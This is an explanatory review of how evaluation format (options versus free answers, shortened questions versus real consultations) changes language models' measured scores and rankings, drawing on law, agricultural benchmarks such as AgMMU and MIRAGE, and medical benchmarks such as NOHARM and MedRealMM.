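In calculation problems, a model can compute a wrong value and still choose the correct option. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models that chose from a list with models that had to write a program to compute the answer. When a model's program gave a result that was far off, the same model often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then picked the nearest option, sometimes stating that its value was not on the list.

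### Law, and how much the rankings change

The legal evidence is less direct. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 free-text questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 90.5% of the time, while no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its free-text answers. The difference does not measure the effect of format, because the two sets contained different questions and the free-text score measures agreement with an expert's reference answer, not the share of answers that were right.

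*LEXam* (2025), the Swiss law benchmark, includes a more controlled experiment that increases the number of options from 4 to 32 while keeping each question and its numbered statements the same. A longer list makes a correct guess less likely, but the model still only has to recognise the answer.

The Colombian results are more useful for rankings. The models' rankings on multiple choice and free text had a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. For Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve medical models, the correlation works out at 0.91. The top four kept their places, while MedGemma 27B fell from fifth to eighth and OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh.

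This fits with the larger changes in ranking that Chandak and colleagues found. When models differ widely in ability, almost any reasonable test will separate the strong from the weak. The format matters more when models have similar scores, and people usually consult a leaderboard to choose between such models.

### When removing the options changes little

Scores do not always fall when the options are removed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used 60 written cases in which a model must decide how urgently a patient needs care, on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Removing the options and the answer instructions, while leaving the case descriptions unchanged, lowered average accuracy across six leading models only slightly, from 81.4% to 80.6%.

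This is probably because the options are the same for every case. They show the model what kind of answer to give but, unlike a list of four arteries, contain no clue about the particular patient.

Results on individual cases could still change a great deal. In an earlier experiment by the same group, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma patient in all 25 of its free-text replies, but chose the matching letter in only 4 of 25 attempts. Two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) looked for the cause inside three small open models. Researchers could read how urgent a case was from the models' internal activity equally well in both formats, but this information was weaker at the point where the model picked its letter.

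Free text caused the opposite problem in four emergency cases that the group had reworded as patients' messages. Graders rated 50% of free-text replies as not urgent enough, compared with 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a letter. In free text, models often advised being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if a home test came back high. Graders had to fit this advice to the four-level scale, and usually chose "within 24 to 48 hours". The models may also have given different advice in the two formats, so marking may not explain the whole difference.

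Options can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, includes questions that five commercial models answered both with and without options. In 19% of cases a model succeeded only with the options, and in 6% only without them. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when options were given.

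### Saturated tests and current models

Removing the options can make a saturated benchmark useful again. On MedQA, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied at 94.7% with options but scored 76.5% and 70.2% without them. Across the four medical benchmarks that Nananukul and Kejriwal used, all twelve models answered the same 47% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so those questions no longer distinguished between them. All twelve answered another 3.5% incorrectly, and an audit by Claude Opus 5.5 found the answer key wrong, outdated or open to dispute for 65 of those 107 questions. A perfect score may therefore not be a sensible target in either format.

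GPQA Diamond is also close to its ceiling, but its top score of about 95% is for the version with options. The 60% score without options came from models available in mid-2025 and a filtered set of questions, so the difference between the two scores is not the current gap between formats.

Comparisons within the same study suggest that stronger models have a smaller gap between their scores with and without options. On questions about the news, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an average gap of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the older and weaker GPT-4o mini. The gap also varies by language, and GPT-5's was 32 points in Arabic.

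A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that a model depends less on the options. A model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess, so its gap would shrink even if it used the options in the same way. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) corrects for this by adding the expected gain from blind guessing to the free-answer score. Applied to Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, the correction gives the following:

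| Model | Without options | Expected with blind guessing | Actual score with options | Unexplained gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.9% | 74.4% | 89.8% | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 60.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 19.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 77.4% | 15.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.5% | 61.4% | 86.1% | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.1% | 47.6% | 62.8% | 15.2 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, scored 24 points lower without the options, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 33 points lower. After the correction for guessing, the drop was about 15 points for both. On these questions, the stronger model's score fell less because it had fewer answers to guess.

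The remaining 15 points may come from recognising an answer or ruling out the alternatives. But a gain of about 15 points would also arise from unanswerable questions alone, if a little over one question in five could not be answered without its options and the model got nearly all of those right when it had them. Repeating the comparison on filtered questions, with equal room for reasoning in both formats, would help separate the two explanations.

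## What is lost when a real consultation is turned into a short question?

The comparisons so far started from exam questions, but two agricultural benchmarks allow a comparison that starts from real consultations. Both draw on the archive of Ask Extension, an online service where university experts and trained volunteers answer the American public's gardening and farming questions. For AgMMU, Gauba and colleagues reduced the conversations to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. For MIRAGE, Dongre and colleagues kept the user's question and photographs and had models write full replies. AIFARMS (2025), the agricultural AI institute that announced both benchmarks, presents AgMMU as a test of factual knowledge and visual understanding, and MIRAGE as a test of expert-level reasoning and decision-making.

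One consultation in MIRAGE concerns a tree with damaged bark. The expert briefly told the worried owner that the cause was not serious and the tree needed no treatment. Two models gave much longer replies. GPT-4.1 explained how trees respond to wounds, then added preventive care and a multi-step plan. Qwen2-VL 72B, an open model from Alibaba, suggested a fungal infection or water stress and gave a checklist of things to do. The expert's main contribution was the advice to do nothing, and neither model was as clear on that point.

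### From a conversation to a single fact

Gauba and colleagues started with 116,231 conversations from 2013 to 2024. Language models did most of the conversion, in three steps:

1. LLaMA-70B, an open model from Meta, sorts the conversations by topic, such as diseases, weeds, pests or nutrient deficiency. General growing advice and anything filed under "other" drops out here, because such questions seldom depend on a picture.
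2. A larger model, LLaMA-405B, extracts individual facts of five kinds: the species, the disease, the insect or pest, the visible symptoms, and what to do. Its instructions include hand-made examples and tell it to check whether the expert gave a fact of that kind at all.
3. GPT-4o turns each selected fact into a question, and for the multiple-choice version it also writes three wrong answers. The question includes the month, the place and some background that LLaMA-405B took from the user's message.

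These steps might turn the tree owner's conversation into the question "What should the owner do about this bark damage?" The options could be to apply a fungicide, wrap the trunk, prune the damaged side, or leave the tree alone. The model would still have to judge the photograph, but it would no longer have to think of leaving the tree alone, because that option would be on the list. In the short-answer version, the wording of the question would suggest that something needs doing.

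The conversion can also drop the conditions attached to advice. An expert might say that a spray is worth using only if the damage spreads, or only before the tree flowers. AgMMU preserves some of this detail, since its reference answers on what to do contain 2.7 separate statements on average. The conversion also has a benefit, because each item tests one thing. A researcher can see which fact a model missed, whereas a poor full reply can go wrong in several ways at once.

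### What the filters remove

Before GPT-4o writes any questions, Gauba and colleagues discard material that would make poor ones. They drop conversations in which the expert neither identifies the problem nor gives advice, because they found that the expert in these was usually unsure. They also drop facts containing words such as "unclear", and advice that sends the user elsewhere, which they detect through words such as "lab" and "arborist".

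Each filter is sensible, because a question needs a correct answer that its author can defend. But an adviser who has only a photograph should sometimes say that it isn't enough and that a laboratory should examine a sample. The filters are meant to prevent such replies from being the correct answer in AgMMU, so a model isn't marked down for always sounding certain, and its score doesn't measure whether it knows when to refer someone to a specialist.

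The last filter changes the mix of questions. In the archive, questions about diseases and general growing advice are far more common than questions about nutrient deficiency or plain identification. Gauba and colleagues evened out the numbers so that the benchmark would cover every kind of knowledge. This gives a more reliable score for the rare kinds, but the average no longer estimates how often a model would help the next person who writes in. That estimate would be

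expected score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ,

where each s is the model's score on one kind of question and each w is that kind's share of real demand. Suppose a model scores 90% on diseases and 50% on nutrient deficiency. With equal weights it averages 70%, but if disease questions are nine times as common, the expected score is 86%. Anyone who knows the real shares can make this correction afterwards. Nobody can correct for the growing advice, the doubtful cases and the referrals, because the benchmark contains no scores for them.

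The filters left about 8,000 facts, which GPT-4o turned into 5,460 questions, accompanied by 12,481 photographs. For the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Gauba and colleagues had people verify the questions and reduced the test to 746 multiple-choice and 746 open-ended questions. The scores below come from the larger, earlier version, which may include flawed questions that the later checks removed.

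### The same models in both formats

All twelve models scored far higher with options than without them. These six show the pattern:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4 | 22.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 73.3 | 15.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 72.5 | 9.8 |
| VILA1.5-13B | 63.0 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.0 | 13.3 |

GPT-4o's gap of 67 points is more than twice the average drop that Nananukul and Kejriwal found on medical questions. Blind guessing explains little of the gap, since it would raise a score of 18% only to 38%.

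Some of the gap comes from the scoring. The multiple-choice score is the share of questions answered with the correct letter. Qwen-7B, a small model, grades the open-ended answers as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. It first splits longer answers into separate statements and compares each one with the reference. Gauba and colleagues then combine the grades into a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lowest number in it. Because the two scores use different scales, the difference between them does not measure only the effect of providing answer options.

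The answer options probably help a great deal with this kind of question, because an insect in a photograph could belong to any of thousands of species. With four names to choose from, a model that can only tell a beetle from a moth may be able to rule out most of them. Someone using the model to identify a pest would have no such list to give it.

GPT-4o also wrote the incorrect options. It ranks first when models are given the options, but second to Gemini 1.5 Pro when they are not. It may be recognising the options it wrote, although a comparison of two models is weak evidence for this.

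Across these twelve models, the rank correlation between formats is 0.52, compared with correlations above 0.9 in medicine and law. Claude 3 Haiku rises from eleventh place to fifth when the answer options are removed, and LLaVA-OneVision falls from fourth to tenth. Eight of the twelve models are within seven points of one another on multiple choice, so small differences can reorder them. The top three are the same models in both formats.

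The format changes which questions are hard. With options, the models did worst at naming insects, diseases and species, and most scored 5 to 10 points higher on symptoms and on what to do. They tended to do worse on symptoms and treatment when they had to answer without options. A developer who used only the multiple-choice scores to decide what to improve would conclude that the model gives good advice but needs to improve at identification, and would often conclude the opposite from the open-ended scores.

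### How MIRAGE scores a full reply

MIRAGE has two tasks for consultations with one question and one reply. In the identification task, which has 4,324 test questions, the user wants to know what a plant, insect or disease is. The model describes what it can see and then gives a name. The name counts as correct if it matches the expert's answer or a known synonym. Dongre and colleagues collected scientific and common names from several biodiversity databases, so "pokeweed" and "*Phytolacca americana*" count as the same answer. Naming a close relative earns no credit. A separate rating from 0 to 4 covers the quality of the explanation.

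GPT-4.1, the best of 22 models from early 2025 or earlier, named 43.9% of the organisms and diseases correctly, and its explanations averaged 3.01 out of 4. The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, named 29.8% correctly. The 43.9% is the average from three model graders. The abstract of the conference version by Dongre and colleagues gives 44.6%, the figure from one of those graders.

In the management task, the user wants to know what to do. Model graders compare the reply with the expert's and give four ratings from 0 to 4. Accuracy measures agreement with the expert's facts and recommendations, and relevance measures whether the reply keeps to the question. Completeness measures how much of the expert's key information the reply covers. Parsimony measures whether it is concise, clear and easy to act on. The composite score counts accuracy twice:

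composite = (2 × accuracy + relevance + completeness + parsimony) / 20.

Dividing the sum by 20, the highest possible total, gives a score between 0 and 1. For GPT-4.1, the sum is 2 × 3.24 + 3.60 + 3.22 + 3.01 = 16.31, so the score is 0.82. This is an average of ratings, not the share of its advice that was right, and even the weakest model scored 0.52.

Replies with different strengths can get the same composite score. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B both scored 0.71. Qwen's replies were more complete (2.88 against 2.43) but less concise (2.43 against 3.00), and the two differences almost cancelled out. Someone choosing a model for busy farmers would want to see the four ratings separately.

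Recommending too much lowers the score only slightly under this formula. If graders lowered a reply's parsimony from 4 to 1 because it obscured "no treatment" with a plan of several steps, the composite would fall by only 0.15. It would fall further if they also counted the unnecessary treatment as inaccurate, as they should. But the formula has no separate term for harm, so needlessly spraying a healthy tree and mistaking a poisonous plant for an edible one both affect the score mainly through accuracy.

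Two of the models were also tested on AgMMU, and GPT-4o's results suggest that a fuller consultation is not always harder. GPT-4o correctly named 39.3% of the subjects in MIRAGE's identification task, but scored no higher than 26.1 on any kind of open-ended question in AgMMU. Claude 3 Haiku did not clearly do better on MIRAGE, where it scored 17.6%, compared with a highest score of 20.3 in AgMMU. The user's words may have given GPT-4o clues that a shortened question omits, and MIRAGE's lists of synonyms make its marking more generous. The two tests also use different photographs and graders, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

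### Deciding whether to ask

Some Ask Extension conversations continue because the expert needs more information. Dongre and colleagues built 861 test cases from these conversations. In each case, the model sees the conversation up to a message from the user, along with any photographs. It must then choose "clarify" and write a question, or "respond" and write an answer.

The correct choice depends on the user's goal, such as identifying a disease, and on two lists, one of facts the conversation has established and one of facts still missing. If a missing fact is essential to the goal, the correct choice is to clarify; otherwise, it is to respond. To build each case, Dongre and colleagues had a model such as GPT-4o read the conversation, including what the user later revealed, and draft the lists and the label. Human reviewers checked a sample.

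| How the choice is made | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 31% |
| Always asking | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 63% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning in writing first | 66% |
| Simple classifier using only the words of the conversation | 70% |
| The same classifier, also given the goal and both lists | 89% |
| Fixed rule, given both lists | 98% |

GPT-4o's 63% is a modest result, since a program that always asked would score 57%. Given the margin of error, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than that program. Qwen 72B scored lower than it would have by making the same choice every time, so some of its replies may not have contained a usable decision.

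Dongre and colleagues conclude from the gap between 63% and 98% that the difficulty lies in noticing what is missing, since the choice is almost automatic once somebody supplies the list of missing facts. This is plausible. A gardener who writes that a tomato plant is wilting does not add that the watering schedule is missing from the message, so the adviser has to know that watering matters.

But the 98% shows only that the labels are consistent with the lists. Both come from the same drafting process, and the labels are defined in terms of the lists, so a rule that applies that definition should recover nearly every label. The result doesn't show that experts would agree with the labels, or that a model could get close to 98% from the conversation alone.

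The 70% is more surprising because it comes from a classifier that had no photographs and relied only on which words occurred in the conversation, yet it beat every language model tested. It had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while the language models worked from instructions. Still, its result suggests that part of the task is learning when Ask Extension's experts tend to ask, which may not be when asking is best. Those experts work through an online form, where a question may delay the answer by hours or days. In a live chat a question takes a few seconds, so a good assistant might reasonably ask more often than they do.

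The test also requires a choice between giving advice and asking a question, though advisers can often do both. A nurse answering the man with tingling fingers could tell him to get a blood test today and ask in the same message whether he has muscle cramps. In MIRAGE, that reply would have to count as either advice or a question.

### How much of the consultation survives in MIRAGE

Dongre and colleagues call MIRAGE a "high-fidelity benchmark" and criticise AgMMU's short questions as unrepresentative of real exchanges between users and experts. MIRAGE preserves much more of the original consultation. Its questions average about 70 words, and its photographs are the ones users took, including those that are blurred or badly lit. However, Dongre and colleagues removed replies in which the expert was unsure or referred the user elsewhere, so MIRAGE's single-question tasks leave out doubt and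 referral nearly as much as AgMMU does.

Models also rewrote much of the text. GPT-4.1-mini removed personal details and mentions of the service, and added information from the title to the question where that helped. About half of the experts' replies linked to further reading, and GPT-4.1 combined each of these replies with the linked pages to produce a longer reference answer. For the identification task, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the replies to describe the visible features and give step-by-step reasoning that leads to the name.

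This editing has a practical justification, since an expert's reply of "this factsheet covers it" helps the user but gives a grader little to compare with a model's answer. However, the expert standard is then no longer quite what an expert wrote. A model may lose points for completeness because it left out something that the expert only linked to, and part of the explanation score measures how closely a model's description resembles one written by GPT-4.1-mini.

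GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini also took the test, and one result could reflect a home advantage. GPT-4.1-mini named fewer subjects correctly than GPT-4o (34.6% against 39.3%), but scored higher for its explanations (2.75 against 2.49) and management advice (0.75 against 0.71). GPT-4.1-mini is also newer than GPT-4o and may write better advice. Grading a sample of replies against the experts' original words would help to settle the question.

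Ask Extension's experts often rely on place and date, which matter a great deal in gardening. Dongre and colleagues recorded both, but their main identification scores come from runs in which the models received only the text and photographs. When they added place and date, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 46.2% according to one grader, and its management ratings rose by no more than 0.04. They conclude that models make little use of this information.

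The test was unfair because it measured the value of context on the "standard" questions, which seemed not to need it. Dongre and colleagues had already moved the consultations in which the expert relied on place or season into a separate "contextual" set. Location should still help a little with identification, since many species have a limited range, and the small gain is consistent with that.

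The questions in the contextual set include the place and time. Reported scores are lower on this set, but the difference is tiny for the leading models. Calculated from the ratings, GPT-4.1's composite score is 0.82 in both sets, and GPT-4o's is 0.71 without the added context and 0.69 with it. This could mean that the models use local information well once they have it, or that the graders give much credit for sound general advice.

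No live user takes part in any of these tasks. In the clarify-or-respond task, a model that asks a question never receives a reply, so it can't use the answer to improve its advice and doesn't have to deal with a user its question has confused. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. MIRAGE tests single moments in a consultation, and a model could handle each of them well but still run a long conversation badly.

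### Reasoning or rare species?

When a model scores 43.9% on a benchmark for "expert-level reasoning", much of the shortfall is probably due to failing to recognise unusual plants and insects rather than to poor reasoning.

Dongre and colleagues built the test set so that every organism and disease in the standard collection appears at least once. The test set therefore has 4,485 plant names for 4,688 consultations about plants, almost a new plant every time. The training set has 1,725 names for 8,742 consultations about plants, or about five per plant. Some names may be duplicates with different spellings, but that can't explain so large a difference. Common plants, which account for many of the questions people send in, have little influence on the score.

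Models do better on the more common subjects. Before any training on MIRAGE's data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 27.7% of the subjects that also appear in the training set, compared with 22.5% of all subjects, and the 32-billion-parameter version named 32.9% and 26.1%. Since this gap existed before training, subjects that occur in both the training and test sets are probably better known. Fine-tuning raised the scores on these subjects to 34.8% for the smaller model and 37.6% for the larger one, but hardly helped with subjects absent from the training set. This suggests that the models learned to recognize particular subjects, because better general reasoning about plants should have helped with both groups.

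How well a model names the subject is also a poor guide to how good its advice is. Google's Gemma 3 27B named 18.9% of the subjects correctly, less than half of GPT-4o's 39.3%, but their composite scores for management advice were 0.70 and 0.71. Many users already know what they are growing, and good advice on watering or pruning often applies to a whole group of plants. The composite score may also be too lenient to separate the two models.

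Evidence from AgMMU supports this. Gauba and colleagues took 150 wrong answers, had the model explain its reasoning before answering again, and asked people to classify the errors. In 56.5% of cases, the model lacked the knowledge to reach the answer, even where it had described the picture correctly. In 18.5%, it misread the picture. In 22.8%, it corrected itself once it reasoned in writing, so these are the clearest failures of reasoning. The remaining 2.2% were refusals.

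The identification score matters because expertise includes knowing rare species. But the gap between 43.9% on MIRAGE and about 90% on a medical exam does not show that models reason badly in real consultations. A more informative experiment would tell the model the correct name and measure how much its advice improves. If the advice stayed poor, the weakness would lie in the reasoning.

### Results from 2026

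The models in these comparisons are old for this field, and newer ones probably do better. The 2026 results on AgMMU come mostly from smaller, specialised models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained AgroNVILA on the image collection that they present in *AgroOmni*. It did poorly on AgMMU at first but improved sharply after a little further training, and its listed accuracy on the multiple-choice disease questions is 70%. GPT-4o had scored above 80% on every kind of multiple-choice question in the earlier version of AgMMU. Newer general models do not always do well on agricultural images either. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on AgroMind, a different benchmark.

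When models answer in their own words, the choice of marking method can decide which one looks best. Wizwand's *Open-Ended Question Answering on AGMMU Open-Ended (test)*, a page that collects published scores, lists four small models on the open-ended half of AgMMU. AgriChat, which specialises in agriculture, comes first when answers are scored by how many word sequences they share with the reference, and last when a model grades them. The two methods rank all four models in exactly opposite order.

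AI AgriBench is a public benchmark led by the University of Illinois's Center for Digital Agriculture (2026). According to AIFARMS, it uses MIRAGE's method of grading long answers. Its questions come from university extension publications instead of messages from the public. The Extension Foundation, which runs Ask Extension, reports in *Independent evaluation* that its own ExtensionBot came sixth of the 27 chatbots on the first leaderboard, behind four general-purpose chatbots, and second among the six agricultural ones. The foundation is a founding member of the group that runs the benchmark, but the scoring was blind. Questions based on publications are easier to check and raise fewer privacy problems than private messages, but they are also likely to be clearer and more complete than what a worried tree owner types into a form.

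## How do medical benchmarks built from real consultations work, and what do they show?

Medical benchmarks have to score harm as well as accuracy, because an error such as a missed blood test can seriously harm a patient. Three recent benchmarks built from consultations do this in different ways. NOHARM grades each action a model recommends to a doctor. In MedRealMM, a model writes a doctor's next message to a patient. HealthBench Professional grades replies to requests that clinicians put to a chatbot. Leading models scored higher than physicians on NOHARM and HealthBench Professional, but not on MedRealMM.

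### How NOHARM rates each action

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) takes its cases from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a written question about a patient and a specialist answers after reading the patient's records. NOHARM, short for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine, has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Doctors altered details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect the patients, and added facts when a case had too little information to answer. The figures below come from the mid-2026 version.

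In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She had recovered and wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen any reaction. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's reply as an example of a weaker answer.

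To grade such replies, the researchers first needed a list of everything a doctor might plausibly do in each case. They asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations, then merged duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions to get 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three board-certified doctors, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its expected benefit to the patient outweighed its expected harm. The scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established procedure for collecting expert judgements, with the World Health Organization's definitions of how severe a harm is.

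| Rating | The experts' view of the action | What counts as an error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Doctors should recommend it | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Doctors should recommend it | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Doctors should recommend it | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing | None | 1/3 |
| 3 | Doctors should not recommend it | Including it | Mild | 1 |
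| 2 | Doctors should not recommend it | Including it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Doctors should not recommend it | Including it | Severe | 24 |

Leaving out an appropriate action is a harm of omission, and recommending an inappropriate one is a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. If they disagreed, it counts as moderate.

### Working out a score

The model being tested never sees the list. It writes its advice freely, and a model grader picks out the recommended actions and matches them to the list. A partly correct action, such as the right drug at the wrong dose, earns half credit. The score combines two fractions:

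recall = weight of the appropriate actions the reply covers / weight of all appropriate actions

precision = weight of the appropriate actions the reply covers / weight of all listed actions it recommends

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a family doctor writes to a specialist about the man with tingling fingers, and the experts rate four actions (the ratings here are invented). An urgent calcium test gets a 9 (weight 24), telling him which symptoms need emergency care gets an 8 (weight 8), and checking his tablets gets a 7 (weight 1). A scan of his neck gets a 3 (weight 1), because he doesn't need it.

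A reply that recommends the calcium test, the tablet check and the scan but omits the emergency symptoms has a recall of 25/33 (0.76) and a precision of 25/26 (0.96), so its F1 is about 0.85. If the reply instead includes the emergency symptoms but omits the calcium test, recall falls to 9/33, precision to 9/10 and F1 to 0.42. Without weights, both replies would score 0.67, since each includes two of the three appropriate actions and one wrong one.

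Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes barely affected the ranking of models. This is a sensible way to get a stable leaderboard, but the weights aren't a medical judgement that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm, and a difference of 0.05 in F1 has no direct clinical meaning.

The formula also penalizes harmless padding only slightly. If the reply that scored 0.85 added three tests of uncertain value, its F1 would fall only to 0.83. The experts were told to ignore financial cost, so a plan full of doubtful tests can score nearly as well as an economical one.

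### How often models made severe errors

The main comparison covered 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines before they answer. Each system made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

Doing nothing can cause only errors of omission, so the 37% is also roughly the share of cases in which all three doctors gave some action the top rating. In the other cases, a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. The weakest system's rate of severe errors was two-thirds that of doing nothing.

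More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and nearly every system had lower recall than precision. The models' recommendations were mostly sound, but their plans were incomplete. Omissions are hard for a busy doctor to notice because an incomplete plan can look complete.

The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no clear differences among them. When the prompt asked for a complete plan, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. Some of the general models' omissions therefore came from how much they wrote, not from missing knowledge.

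Each case also has ten variants. Doctors chose changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, that made the case look different without affecting what the specialist should recommend. Every model scored lower on these variants, but the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models' did.

To test for contamination, Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. They gave two models the published answers, one through its prompt and the other through fine-tuning. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the comparison showed this pattern, so memorised answers probably don't explain their scores.

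A "potentially severe error" is one that could lead to harm if a doctor treated the reply as a complete plan and added nothing. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor asking a narrow question might not expect the reply to cover. The percentages are most useful for comparing systems and for showing that omissions are the main problem.

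### Why a list of options cannot reveal an omission

A multiple-choice exam gives the model a list of possible actions. NOHARM also uses such a list, but only the grader sees it.

An exam question about the man with tingling fingers might offer a calcium test, a neck scan, a sleeping tablet or waiting for his next appointment. A model that picks the calcium test gets full marks, even though it was given the idea by the list, as it would be in a multiple-choice question about the owner of the damaged tree. The model also can't lose marks for failing to mention the emergency symptoms, because the question asks for only one action. Letting the model select every option that applies would test whether it recognises all the right actions, but the list would still remind it of each one.

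Multiple-choice exams can reveal errors of commission, since a model can pick a dangerous option, but these made up less than a fifth of severe errors on NOHARM. Exams can also detect the ignorance behind some omissions. A model that doesn't know that thyroid surgery can lower blood calcium would probably fail both kinds of test. But an exam doesn't detect when a model knows this and fails to mention it.

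NOHARM's precision score counts only recommendations that match an item on its list, so a dangerous suggestion that nobody anticipated would not lower the score. Older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 helped write the list, and newer models may make mistakes that it does not include.

### How MedRealMM picks a moment and grades the reply

NOHARM's cases are questions that doctors asked other doctors. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses consultations between doctors and patients at JD Health, a large Chinese internet hospital. Patients there write in fragments over several messages and upload photographs of rashes, laboratory reports or prescriptions. The benchmark has 5,620 consultations from 64 medical departments, all with at least one image from the patient.

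A model can't take part in a conversation that has already happened, and simulated patients tend to be more orderly than real ones. Zhou and colleagues instead cut each conversation off at one demanding moment:

1. A language model reads the whole conversation and marks the points where the doctor had to do clinical work, such as taking a history or recommending treatment, and not just acknowledge a message.
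2. Another model call checks whether the patient's images up to that point could change what a good doctor would say.
3. If several points qualify, the one with the highest combined score becomes the test. The tested model sees everything up to the patient's last message and writes the doctor's next reply.

Physicians who checked 200 of these moments rejected only one.

Claude Opus 4.7 drafted a separate rubric for each case from the conversation and the treating doctor's actual reply, then revised it over three rounds of physicians' comments. In a case of athlete's foot, for example, one criterion originally gave eight points for advising both a full course of treatment and daily foot care. After a physician commented, the model split it into five points for the full course of treatment and three for the foot care, so a reply could earn credit for one without the other.

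Positive criteria earn up to 20 points each, and negative criteria deduct up to 20 for errors such as unsafe advice or unsupported claims. Because JD Health limits the length of doctors' messages, the rubric also includes a length limit. The score is

score = (points for positive criteria met − points for errors made) / total positive points,

and anything below zero counts as zero.

Suppose the athlete's foot rubric also gave 12 points for recognising the fungal infection in the photograph, and took away 10 for recommending a steroid cream alone, which can make the infection worse. (Both numbers are invented.) A reply that only named the infection would score 12/20, or 60%. A reply that also explained the course of treatment but recommended the steroid cream alone would score (17 − 10)/20, or 35%.

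Because scores stop at zero, a useless reply and a dangerous one can both score zero, so the average can't show how often a model gives dangerous advice. NOHARM avoids this problem by reporting severe errors separately.

### What MedRealMM found

On the full benchmark, the doctors' original replies scored higher than all 19 models, and the best models scored around 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more positive criteria than the doctors, but the doctors scored higher overall because they made fewer of the errors listed in the negative criteria.

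Those doctors were expected to respond within about 20 seconds, so Zhou and colleagues asked physicians to write new replies for 200 cases, with plenty of time and access to reference works.

| Who wrote the reply | Score on the 200 cases |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ample time | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7% |
| Treating doctors on the platform | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.8% |
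| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% |

On this sample, Claude Opus 4.7 and the treating doctors were practically tied. The evidence that models trail physicians on MedRealMM is therefore much stronger for physicians who have time to think than for those answering at the platform's normal pace.

The models' largest weakness was taking a history. The treating doctors scored about 70% at this stage, while every model scored below 50%. A good reply at this stage often has to ask for missing information instead of giving an answer, and models also struggled with this in MIRAGE's clarify-or-respond task. Models also did poorly when they had to explain a diagnosis and recommend treatment in the same message, with most scoring below 40%.

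Showing the images to the leading models raised their scores by 14 to 20 points. This is unsurprising, since the selection process kept only moments when an image could change the reply. Models specialised in medicine scored lowest. Most could not read images, and those that could gained less than six points from them.

The gap between the treating doctors and the best model was widest in traditional Chinese medicine, at 14 points. Part of this gap may reflect local practice that is rare in the models' training data and that an English-language exam would never test.

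Claude's top ranking among the models should be treated with some caution, because Claude Opus 4.7 also drafted and revised the rubrics, which may therefore favour points it tends to make. The physicians' revisions should have reduced this advantage, but probably did not remove it.

### From HealthBench to HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released the original HealthBench in 2025. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. Zhou and colleagues list it as about 5,000 conversations from synthetic sources, so it resembles a consultation benchmark more in its answers and grading than in its questions. Its rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation.

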